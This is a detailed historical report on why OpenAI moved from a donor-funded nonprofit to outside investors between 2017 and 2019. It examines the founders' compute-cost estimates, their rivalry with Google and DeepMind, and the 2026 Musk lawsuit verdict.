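# Keeping pace with DeepMind as OpenAI's case for outside capital, 2017–2019

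## OpenAI, DeepMind and the argument for outside money

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By the end of 2019 it had a for-profit arm, private investors and a billion dollars from Microsoft. Its leaders explained the change mostly by their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They had come to think that AGI would take far more "compute" (computing power and the chips and cloud services that supply it) than donors could pay for, and that Google already had it. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, later sued over the change. The case reached a jury in the spring of 2026 and ended without a ruling on whether the change was justified.

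### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI's founders saw Google as the rival from the start. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a startup that succeeded. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' published correspondence. According to TIME (2026), Musk had much the same motive, fearing that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it.

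Google had two AI groups at the time. DeepMind was a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and Google Brain was a separate research group with many more chips. OpenAI's founders tended to think of DeepMind when they worried about who would get to AGI first, and of Google Brain when they counted hardware. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". When the founders wrote "Google", they could mean either group or both.

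Musk and Altman co-chaired OpenAI. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, ran much of its daily business and kept a private journal. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher recruited from Google, set much of the scientific direction. Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others in 2017 and later joined OpenAI's board.

In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of a founding statement. Both drafts described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and Altman's added that this freedom would let the laboratory concentrate on doing the most good. Musk had been unsure about the nonprofit form, however. On 20 November he had told Altman that it would "probably" be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He thought the plan to pay researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock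 confused their incentives, and he did not mention the cost of compute. At least one founder was therefore leaning toward a company well before anyone at OpenAI had worked out what AGI might cost.

### A billion dollars announced

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought the figure would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending," so he told them to announce a commitment of $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others did not provide.

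The nonprofit received far less than the announced sum. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of about $135 million, or between an eighth and a seventh of the announced sum. At trial, both sides put Musk's contribution at $38 million, given over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

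At the time, Musk thought his share was larger. Brockman's journal for November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), describes Musk complaining that he never expected to provide 70 percent of the cash contributions and that people named on the website had not paid. The two sets of figures need not conflict, since Musk was talking about cash up to late 2017 and OpenAI's total has no such limit.

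Part of the missing $865 million or so reflects a quarrel with one donor, which makes the gap weaker evidence that donors would not pay than it first appears. Musk had promised to make up any shortfall, and by OpenAI's account he withheld money in late 2017, during an argument over who would control the laboratory. But even a billion dollars paid in full would not have covered a single year if OpenAI was right that it needed billions every year.

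### Nonprofits, B-corps and ordinary companies

A nonprofit has no owners, and its donors get no shares. A board runs it for a stated purpose, and any surplus has to go back into that purpose. A nonprofit can pay high salaries, as OpenAI did, but it cannot raise very large sums for a risky project in the usual way, by selling investors a share of its future profits.

An ordinary company (a "C corp" in the founders' emails, after a category in American tax law) belongs to its shareholders, who elect its directors and own its profits.

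Like an ordinary company and unlike a charity, a public benefit corporation belongs to its shareholders, who may profit without limit. But its charter also names a public purpose that the directors must weigh against the shareholders' returns. The founders usually called this a "B-corp", which is strictly the name of a private certification, but they used the two terms interchangeably.

These forms can also be combined, because a nonprofit can own shares in a company or control one. On a call in September 2017, Sutskever raised the idea of keeping the nonprofit and adding a C corp, then said he found it less appealing because such a company would not be "beholden" to the mission. Musk agreed, said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, and said the nonprofit should survive "in some form". In 2019 OpenAI adopted a partnership that the nonprofit controlled and that capped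 investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI now consists of a public benefit corporation and a nonprofit that holds a stake in it, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

### The keeping-pace argument

The case for investors, here called the keeping-pace argument, has four steps.

1. Building AGI takes compute on a scale that keeps growing. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year.
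2. Google has that compute. Unless someone matches it, Google will get to AGI first or make every other laboratory irrelevant.
3. Donations cannot buy compute on that scale.
4. The money must therefore come from outside capital, meaning investors who expect a return.

The argument as laid out here depends on further assumptions. Step 2 gives OpenAI a reason to act only if a Google victory would be bad, or at least worse than a victory by OpenAI. The founders believed this from the beginning but seldom argued for it. The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that donors and investors are the only possible sources of money, but the founders considered others. The December post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a three-stage plan that Brockman sent Musk in July 2017. The plan began with a nonprofit, moved to a for-profit company in 2018 and ended, at no stated date,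 with a "government project". A laboratory can also get compute below its market price. In September 2016, Altman relayed an offer from Microsoft of $60 million of compute for $10 million.

According to Michigan Public's account of the trial, the founders wanted a for-profit arm in 2017 to attract researchers as well as to raise money. Unlike a charity, a company can give its staff shares. Attracting researchers was also part of keeping pace, since DeepMind and Google were bidding for the same few people, but this motive would have existed even if compute had been cheap.

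The larger difficulty is how little step 4 settles. It calls for investors and is silent on who should run the company, how much the investors may earn and what becomes of the nonprofit. People who accepted all four steps could want quite different things, and they did:

- In the fall of 2017 Musk sought a for-profit company with himself as chief executive and majority owner, and he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. The others refused to give one person that much control.
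- By early 2018 he wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, which he called the only path that could "hold a candle to Google".
- In between, he and the others briefly favored raising $10 billion by selling newly created digital tokens to the public.
- In March 2019, after Musk had left, OpenAI announced its capped-profit partnership, and Microsoft invested later that year.

These plans were incompatible, since OpenAI could not be both a part of Tesla and an independent laboratory under a nonprofit board. An argument that supports all of them may explain why OpenAI sought a great deal of money, but it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI accepted the particular funding and terms it did.

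### Evidence from two sides of a lawsuit

Almost everything public about these decisions came out because of Musk's litigation, which began in early 2024. OpenAI published emails in March and December of that year to rebut him. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal through discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and their filings quoted passages that supported their case. OpenAI answered in January 2026 with longer extracts, also chosen to support its case.

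Musk's lawyers quoted selectively from the records. They wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of the September 2017 call, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something that is an "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The filing left out the second half of that phrase, which changes the meaning considerably. The lawyers also quoted Brockman's line from 6 November 2017 that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". According to notes from the same day, Sutskever said he could also be happy in a nonprofit.

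OpenAI has also read too much into its documents. Its December 2024 post says that in the summer of 2017 "we and Elon agreed" on a for-profit as the next step. The first exhibit is a text message of 13 July, in which Brockman reports only that Musk thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". The agreement is clear enough by the September call, so the claim holds up, but the July message alone would not support it. Some passages in the published emails are also blacked out, and one of the journal extracts has a cut in the middle.

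Parts of Brockman's journal are awkward for OpenAI even in context. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was weighing a demand from Musk that he and Sutskever commit themselves to the nonprofit, that he thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert, and that they never accepted. This explanation is consistent with the entry.

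The trial added sworn testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among others. They were recalling events from eight or nine years earlier, and the main witnesses had a great deal at stake. Musk owns a competitor, xAI. Brockman disclosed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies, such as the chipmaker Cerebras, that have since signed large deals with OpenAI, according to Musk's lawyers and trial evidence cited in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer told jurors that the defendants could not win if the jury did not believe Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer answered that no document and no other witness supported Musk's account (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman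 Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026).

The best evidence is therefore what people wrote in 2017 and 2018, especially if it went against their own interest or they sent it to someone who could contradict them. Later explanations, including sworn testimony, deserve less weight.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Two main claims remained against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. For the first, Musk alleged that he had given money for a charitable purpose and that they had diverted it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

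On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable-trust claim, according to Local News Matters.

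The law allowed three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Finet in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. Musk filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so the cut-offs were in August 2021 and August 2022. He testified that he realized the truth only in late 2022, when he heard of a $10 billion Microsoft investment. OpenAI pointed to much earlier signs, including the capped-profit arrangement of 2019. Musk replied that he had no reason to sue over that arrangement because the cap on returns kept it from betraying the nonprofit's purpose. By his own account, then, OpenAI's wrongdoing came after 2019.

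The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal reported in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, still called the result substantive, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Musk is right on the narrow point that no court has decided whether OpenAI's change of structure was justified. A verdict on the merits might not have decided that either, because the charitable-trust claim depended on what the founders had promised a donor, not on whether Google's lead left them any alternative to investors.

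Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The University of Western Australia's commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal judges will keep to a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's place should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

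## How OpenAI estimated the computing power it would need

In February 2016 Sutskever still considered ideas more important than hardware. Musk complained to him that month that AI researchers were taking surprisingly long to "figure out concepts", which Musk thought did not sound very hard. Sutskever replied that there were several other unsolved problems, such as learning from unlabeled data and carrying knowledge from one task to another. He said nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked "key ideas", which came from top people. Computers might also be too slow, but he saw no way to tell. He thought massive clusters, meaning large numbers of chips wired together, were worth having but mattered less.

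Sixteen months later he had changed his mind about clusters. He explained why in updates to Musk and Brockman dated 12 June and 12 July 2017. The July update contains the earliest published estimate of what AGI would cost. OpenAI, which released both updates, says it realized in "early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars for compute, but the oldest document it offers as evidence is the June update.

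### Why large clusters began to matter

A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once, or it can use all the chips on one big experiment to finish it sooner. In June Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He wrote that until recently nobody could spread a single experiment over many machines. Google's extra chips had let it run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university group could still compete.

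By mid-2017 several groups had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs (the chips on which most AI models are trained) with hundreds of CPUs (ordinary processors). This let them run an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months to accomplish its projects "even in theory". Musk answered the next day that they should find the least expensive way to stop compute from being a constraint.

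The July update, headed "The business of building AGI", claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Sutskever attributed this to human psychology, saying that researchers lose track of longer experiments and choose a bigger model if an experiment is shorter. The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. If researchers won't wait more than about ten days, they can enlarge a run mainly by getting more chips or faster ones. Hardware then limits what they can discover, which Sutskever compared to the way the size of a particle accelerator limits what physicists can find.

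The 7-to-10-day rule was rough. OpenAI later published training times for nine well-known systems in the appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, its 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". Only two took between 7 and 10 days, and the others ranged from 4 days to 30. This hardly weakens the argument, which depends only on researchers being unwilling to wait many months for a result.

Sutskever's argument about ideas was weaker than his argument about hardware. He still thought the field was "missing several key ideas", including how to build systems that are curious or that look for deep causes. But he now expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to try them. His evidence was that neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, had worked as soon as computers were fast enough. That shows a good idea can fail for lack of hardware, but not that more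 hardware will lead researchers to the missing ideas. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", which is close to what he had believed in 2016.

The most important idea of that summer took little computing power. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI later built its GPT language models. OpenAI estimated the compute behind that paper at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Google's big translation system of the year before had taken about 79, almost 900 times as much. Transformers became expensive later, when OpenAI and others made them bigger.

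### From 600 GPUs to $10 billion

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the equipment would cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 for each added GPU, and that running costs would be $5–6 million over the next year. He also wanted the staff to grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

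In the parts of the email that OpenAI has released, he gave neither the reason nor a growth rate, and the rate makes a great deal of difference. The table assumes $12 million in hardware spending in the first year and leaves out salaries and running costs.

| Year | Spending triples: that year | Spending triples: total so far | Spending grows tenfold: that year | Spending grows tenfold: total so far |
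|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2017–18) | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $36 million | $48 million | $120 million | $132 million |
| 3 | $108 million | $156 million | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 4 (2020–21) | $324 million | $480 million | $12 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 5 | $972 million | $1.5 billion | | |
| 6 | $2.9 billion | $4.4 billion | | |
| 7 (2023–24) | $8.7 billion | $13.1 billion | | |

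The total passes $10 billion in the seventh year if spending triples annually and in the fourth if it grows tenfold. With tripling, the first four years of hardware would have cost less than half of the billion dollars that OpenAI announced in 2015. With tenfold growth, the whole billion would have been gone during the third year. Sutskever's estimate therefore implied that donations would eventually fall short, but not whether this would happen in 2019 or in 2022. (He may also have meant the price of the final machine and not the sum of all spending, which would make the total higher still.)

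The ceiling probably depended on a forecast about chips. Sutskever saw "good reason to believe" that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years, because companies were designing highly parallel chips for neural networks. With the resulting speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times, OpenAI could have bought vastly more compute by 2021 even without increasing its budget.

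By November the founders had told Musk that OpenAI would eventually need to raise $10 billion, according to OpenAI, and he thought this impossible. According to Brockman's notes, Musk predicted that donors who saw the number would "run to the hills". In July, the same figure had been an upper limit on the cost of hardware, and OpenAI has published no calculation that connects that limit to the fundraising target.

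### What Dota 2 showed about scale

OpenAI's best evidence for spending more on compute came from Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version. Its program learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. CPUs ran many copies of the game while GPUs adjusted the neural network based on the results, so adding processors gave the program more practice per day.

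In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores and that adding more improved performance. OpenAI's program beat top professionals in one-on-one games on 11 August 2017. Sutskever had expected the five-player game to need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-player version, "possibly more". For the full game in 2018, OpenAI used 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. That was roughly a hundred times as many CPU cores as in June 2017.

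OpenAI did find that the same method kept improving as it was given far more processors. But a video game is an unusually favorable case because it supplies unlimited practice and a clear score. A robot handling real objects has neither, nor does a scientist looking for the cause of something. The Dota numbers are also weak support for the request for 5,000 GPUs. The Dota project used 256 GPUs in 2018, fewer than half the number OpenAI already had in July 2017. The big increase was in CPUs, and Sutskever had written in June that OpenAI had enough of those. OpenAI did have other projects that needed GPUs, including a robot hand.

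At the 2026 trial, witnesses gave Dota an even larger role. Altman testified that the 2017 success made the founders realize they had to raise a great deal of money for computers, according to The Mendocino Voice. Sutskever told jurors that progress in AI takes a big computer "because the brain is a big computer", with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). The emails suggest a somewhat different order, since Sutskever had written down the $10 billion figure a month before the August win. In the published text of his two updates, he did not use the size of the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would take. The win, which Musk called "the triggering event" that same evening, seems to have mattered because it moved people to act on an estimate they already had.

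### The plan to get ahead with Cerebras

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to surpass Google in computing hardware. The July update lists an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed, and he described two hardware options. Someone whose name OpenAI has blacked out said he could build a card with four chips in two years. Sutskever thought the card would equal the coming third generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and that enough of these cards would put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. He rated the design of Cerebras, a chip startup, far above both the card and the TPU. He thought that if Cerebras's chips were real, exclusive access to them would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone.

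Cerebras's approach suited the problem Sutskever had described in June. When a laboratory spreads one experiment over many GPUs, the links between them become a bottleneck. According to Glitchwire's *What OpenAI saw in Cerebras*, Cerebras keeps the work on one chip, so data does not have to leave the chip.

Customers can rarely stop a chip company from selling to their rivals, so exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware pointed toward a merger or a purchase. On 13 July Brockman discussed a "reverse merger" with Musk. They then discussed whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit, which Brockman described as a separate question from Cerebras. But eight days later his plan for 2018 was a for-profit company doing both AI research and hardware. In September he and Sutskever were still discussing a purchase, and they objected to buying through Tesla because it had a duty to its shareholders. A nonprofit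 has no shares to offer a chip company's owners, so the hardware plan gave the founders a reason to want a for-profit even if donors could have paid for 5,000 GPUs.

According to Glitchwire, Brockman and Altman both invested personally in Cerebras in 2017 without telling Musk. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* also reports that Brockman acknowledged in court that he had invested in the company. These investments are a reason to discount their enthusiasm for the merger, although Sutskever made the technical case for it. The merger never happened, and OpenAI later became a Cerebras customer in a deal worth more than $20 billion.

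### Enough money for 2018

On 6 November 2017, four months after Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs "ASAP", Brockman estimated in his journal that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. He added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

The passage starts as a draft of what to tell Musk, who was pressing him to commit to the nonprofit, so Brockman may have been preparing a bargaining position as much as making a forecast. A low figure would have helped him argue for waiting. But OpenAI's later spending supports his estimate. Its expenses for 2018 were $51.5 million, about a third of his ceiling, according to the tax return reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

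Brockman did not deny that OpenAI would need billions later. In the same entry, he recorded Zilis asking how a nonprofit would ever raise that much. His "hypothesis" was that success with the robot hand and the five-player game would create a "totally diff world", apparently one in which raising money would be easier. At the end of 2017, the case for bringing in investors was based on a forecast of costs some years away.

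Altman was equally relaxed in December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its capped-profit arm. He told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". The nonprofit ended that month with $18.9 million in cash, which would have lasted four to five months at the 2018 rate of spending. Altman must have been counting on money OpenAI had not yet received.

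### What OpenAI spent on compute

OpenAI's tax returns show that cloud computing had become its largest expense by 2018. In 2016 it spent $2.3 million on cloud computing, a fifth of its $11.2 million in expenses, and $7.1 million on staff, according to the return published by Civic Intelligence. In 2018 it spent $30.6 million on cloud computing, about 59 percent of all expenses and twice what it spent on staff. Its cloud spending had grown thirteenfold in two years, or about 3.6 times a year.

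OpenAI rented compute instead of buying the big cluster that Sutskever had priced. All the equipment on the nonprofit's books at the end of 2018 had cost less than $2 million. OpenAI's cloud bill for that year was well above the $17–18 million he had budgeted for the first year of a 5,000-GPU cluster.

At the trial, Brockman gave a different figure for 2017. He testified that computing had cost roughly $30 million that year and would cost $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI cannot have spent that much on computing in 2017, because its total expenses that year were $28.7 million. Staff accounted for $15.8 million of that, which leaves at most $12.9 million for compute and everything else. Brockman may have been thinking of 2018 or counting discounted compute at full price.

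Spending grew by an average of about 2.5 times a year from the 2018 bill to the $50 billion expected for 2026. This was slower than tripling and much slower than tenfold growth, but the 2026 figure is still five times the $10 billion ceiling. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026) adds that OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030.

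These later totals include the cost of answering users' requests, which Sutskever was not trying to estimate. Answering requests accounted for $1.8 billion of the roughly $6 billion spent on compute in 2024, according to figures that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers approximately correct. That leaves around $4 billion for research and training in one year, and AGI had still not been built by late 2026. Sutskever's ceiling was much too low, which makes it harder to believe that donors could have paid for the whole project.

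### "AI and Compute" and the price of GPT-3

OpenAI published a version of Sutskever's argument in "AI and Compute", which estimated the compute used to train well-known systems, from the image recognizer AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in the largest single training run had grown 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. Faster chips explained part of the increase, but most of it came about because researchers had found ways to use more chips at once and had been willing to pay for them.

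The same method gives a rough estimate of what 5,000 GPUs could have done. If each GPU had a top speed of ten trillion operations per second and ran at a third of it, as OpenAI usually assumed, the 600 GPUs OpenAI had in July 2017 would have delivered about 20 petaflop/s-days in ten days, close to what Google had used in an automated search for better network designs. In the same time, 5,000 GPUs would have delivered about 165 petaflop/s-days, twice what Google's translation system had used but only a tenth of what AlphaGo Zero had used. For at most $18 million, OpenAI could have matched the computation used in nearly every experiment on its own list except DeepMind's largest.

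Keeping up with the trend would have been much harder. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. It thought the growth could last several more years because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But if chips get no cheaper, $5 million growing tenfold a year becomes $500 billion in five years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined how long it could last.

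The rapid growth in computing power stopped almost at once. Compute in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years, according to the forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. To stay on the trend, someone would have had to train a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The post estimates that GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million to train.

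OpenAI's donors gave $49.9 million in 2018, enough to pay for the GPT-3 training run at least four times. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and must have cost far less to train. Its training must have accounted for only part of OpenAI's $30.6 million cloud bill for 2018.

The price of GPT-3's final training run doesn't show that donations could have paid for the model, because it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of building a large enough machine. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI wanted help with "very capital-intensive projects like building giant data centers", AM 870 The Answer reported. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* recommends calculating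 upper and lower bounds, partly because a chip's retail price includes a large profit for its maker. Even so, the training runs that made OpenAI known for language models cost much less than the talk of billions in 2017 would suggest. OpenAI later spent billions on larger models and on serving hundreds of millions of users.

### Sutskever's predictions

The two updates contain several predictions with dates, which give some idea of how far to trust the forecasts about cost.

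| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program solves one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | A month late |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | End of August 2017 | Still unsolved in 2026 |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates a pair of balls | December 2017 | In December 2018 Altman was still planning to release demonstrations the next year |
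| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still unsolved in 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but AI had proved several by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed, but AI matched the best human contestants in 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right: GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022 |
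| Overnight experiments use enough compute for "an actual chance" of AGI, given the right algorithm | 2021 at the earliest | No AGI by late 2026 |

Sutskever allowed another two to four years to find the algorithm, which put AGI somewhere between 2023 and 2025 on his fastest schedule. He was usually right about what AI would come to do but wrong about when, often by five years or more. His forecast about chips was less accurate. The post on "AI and Compute" noted that chips had not "vastly improved" since GPT-3, in a period when Sutskever had expected them to become ten times faster every year. He was also asking OpenAI's largest donor for funding in the same email, which gave him little incentive to be cautious.

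He misjudged the method as well. In 2017 he called self-play a "key path to AGI" and expected researchers to find the algorithm in a competitive simulation, something like a larger Dota. The systems that made OpenAI famous learned mainly from text, an area where he had said in 2016 that the field was "doing pretty badly". Those systems improved as OpenAI gave them more compute. His belief in large clusters therefore held for a kind of AI he had not had in mind, which supports it better than any evidence he could have cited in 2017.

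## How far behind Google and DeepMind OpenAI was

Sutskever thought large clusters mattered a great deal, and in his July 2017 update, which OpenAI later published, he estimated how many GPUs the main rivals had. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had left to run Tesla's AI work, sent Musk a count of conference papers and an estimate of DeepMind's budget. The founders' published emails contain few other numbers on how far ahead Google was.

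In February 2016, Musk told the others that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In the same message he wrote that DeepMind, given its resources, probably had a more than 10 percent chance of "creating a deep mind" within two or three years.

### Who had the chips

| Laboratory | GPUs in July 2017, by Sutskever's estimate | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 | 167 times as many |
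| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000–20,000 | 25 to 33 times as many |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program | The rented GPUs alone were 8 times as many |
| OpenAI | 600 | |

Sutskever named no source for these estimates in the published text, but he had worked at Google until late 2015, so he was better placed to guess than most people. He wrote that Brain had "an order of magnitude or two" more GPUs than anyone else, or 10 to 100 times as many, but by his own estimates it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook.

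The estimates also suggest that DeepMind, the laboratory that worried Musk most, had to ration its GPUs. Each researcher got 50 for what Sutskever called "question asking", presumably exploratory experiments. For AlphaGo, DeepMind had to rent chips from Google Brain. Sutskever had also heard that whenever people at Brain ran neural networks, they used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind.

OpenAI still had far fewer GPUs per person than DeepMind, where twelve researchers had as many between them as all 55 people at OpenAI. Sutskever was asking for 5,000 GPUs, which would have cost at most $12 million in equipment. OpenAI planned to employ 80 people by January 2018, so this would have given each of them about 60 GPUs, more than a DeepMind researcher's usual share. The total would have equaled what DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo.

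Google Brain would still have had 20 times as many GPUs. At Sutskever's figure of about $2,700 per GPU, matching Brain's entire stock would have cost roughly $270 million, plus another $100–120 million a year at his rate for running costs. These figures leave out buildings and engineers, and Google was going to keep expanding. Even so, closing the gap with Brain as it stood in the summer of 2017 would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the $10 billion the founders were soon discussing.

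A count of GPUs is a crude measure. It understates Google's position by leaving out its TPUs, but it also exaggerates Google's advantage if Sutskever was right that the size of experiments mattered far more than their number. His July example of a single model trained on many chips was one that Facebook had spread over 256 GPUs. OpenAI could have run two experiments of that size at once. A laboratory with 100,000 GPUs could run hundreds, but Sutskever had described that kind of advantage a month earlier as "not a great advantage". Google's real edge was in the few projects that could use thousands of chips, such as AlphaGo and an automated search for better network designs.

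OpenAI could also rent compute, and for a time it rented from Google, the company it was founded to keep from getting to AGI first. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". Relying on Google was uncomfortable, since a supplier can raise its prices or refuse to renew. But because OpenAI could rent Google's chips, its budget, rather than its 600 GPUs, limited the experiments it could run.

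### Eighty-three papers

Karpathy first compared institutions by their research papers. On 31 January 2018 he sent Musk a chart of submissions to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, sorted by institution and by whether reviewers had accepted them. Google had submitted 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy wrote that Google was "dominating", but he called the count an imperfect measure because some companies might not prioritize publishing. Within an hour Musk had forwarded the email to OpenAI's other leaders and wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

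The chart could not support such a strong conclusion. Submissions include rejected papers, and a bigger laboratory will submit more papers whether or not its researchers are better. The four universities together had submitted 80 to 120 papers, about as many as Google or more. ICLR received over 900 submissions that year, so Google's share was less than a tenth. (Later the same day Karpathy told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research", which the chart does not support.) His email also gave no number for OpenAI or DeepMind, the two laboratories Musk most wanted to compare.

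A count like this gives some idea of how many people an institution has working on a subject and how many directions they can try at once, and Google was clearly ahead on both. But a published paper is poor evidence of a lead that others cannot close, because anyone can read it. Karpathy wrote that night that other laboratories could almost immediately rebuild any published advance in algorithms. He was warning that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its work, since Google could copy the work and run it at a larger scale. By the same reasoning, other laboratories could rebuild the advances in Google's 83 papers.

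DeepMind also copied from OpenAI in at least one area. On 20 July 2017, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. DeepMind's technical papers acknowledged this.

### Brockman's list of breakthroughs

Brockman replied to Musk that evening. He wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so it did not try to maximize acceptances. He expected OpenAI to have the most accepted papers in the field per person who submitted any. He did not calculate the figure, and the ratio he chose favors a small, selective laboratory.

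He preferred to compare working systems. He counted two major demonstrations in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's program for one-on-one Dota 2. "We benchmark well on this axis," he wrote.

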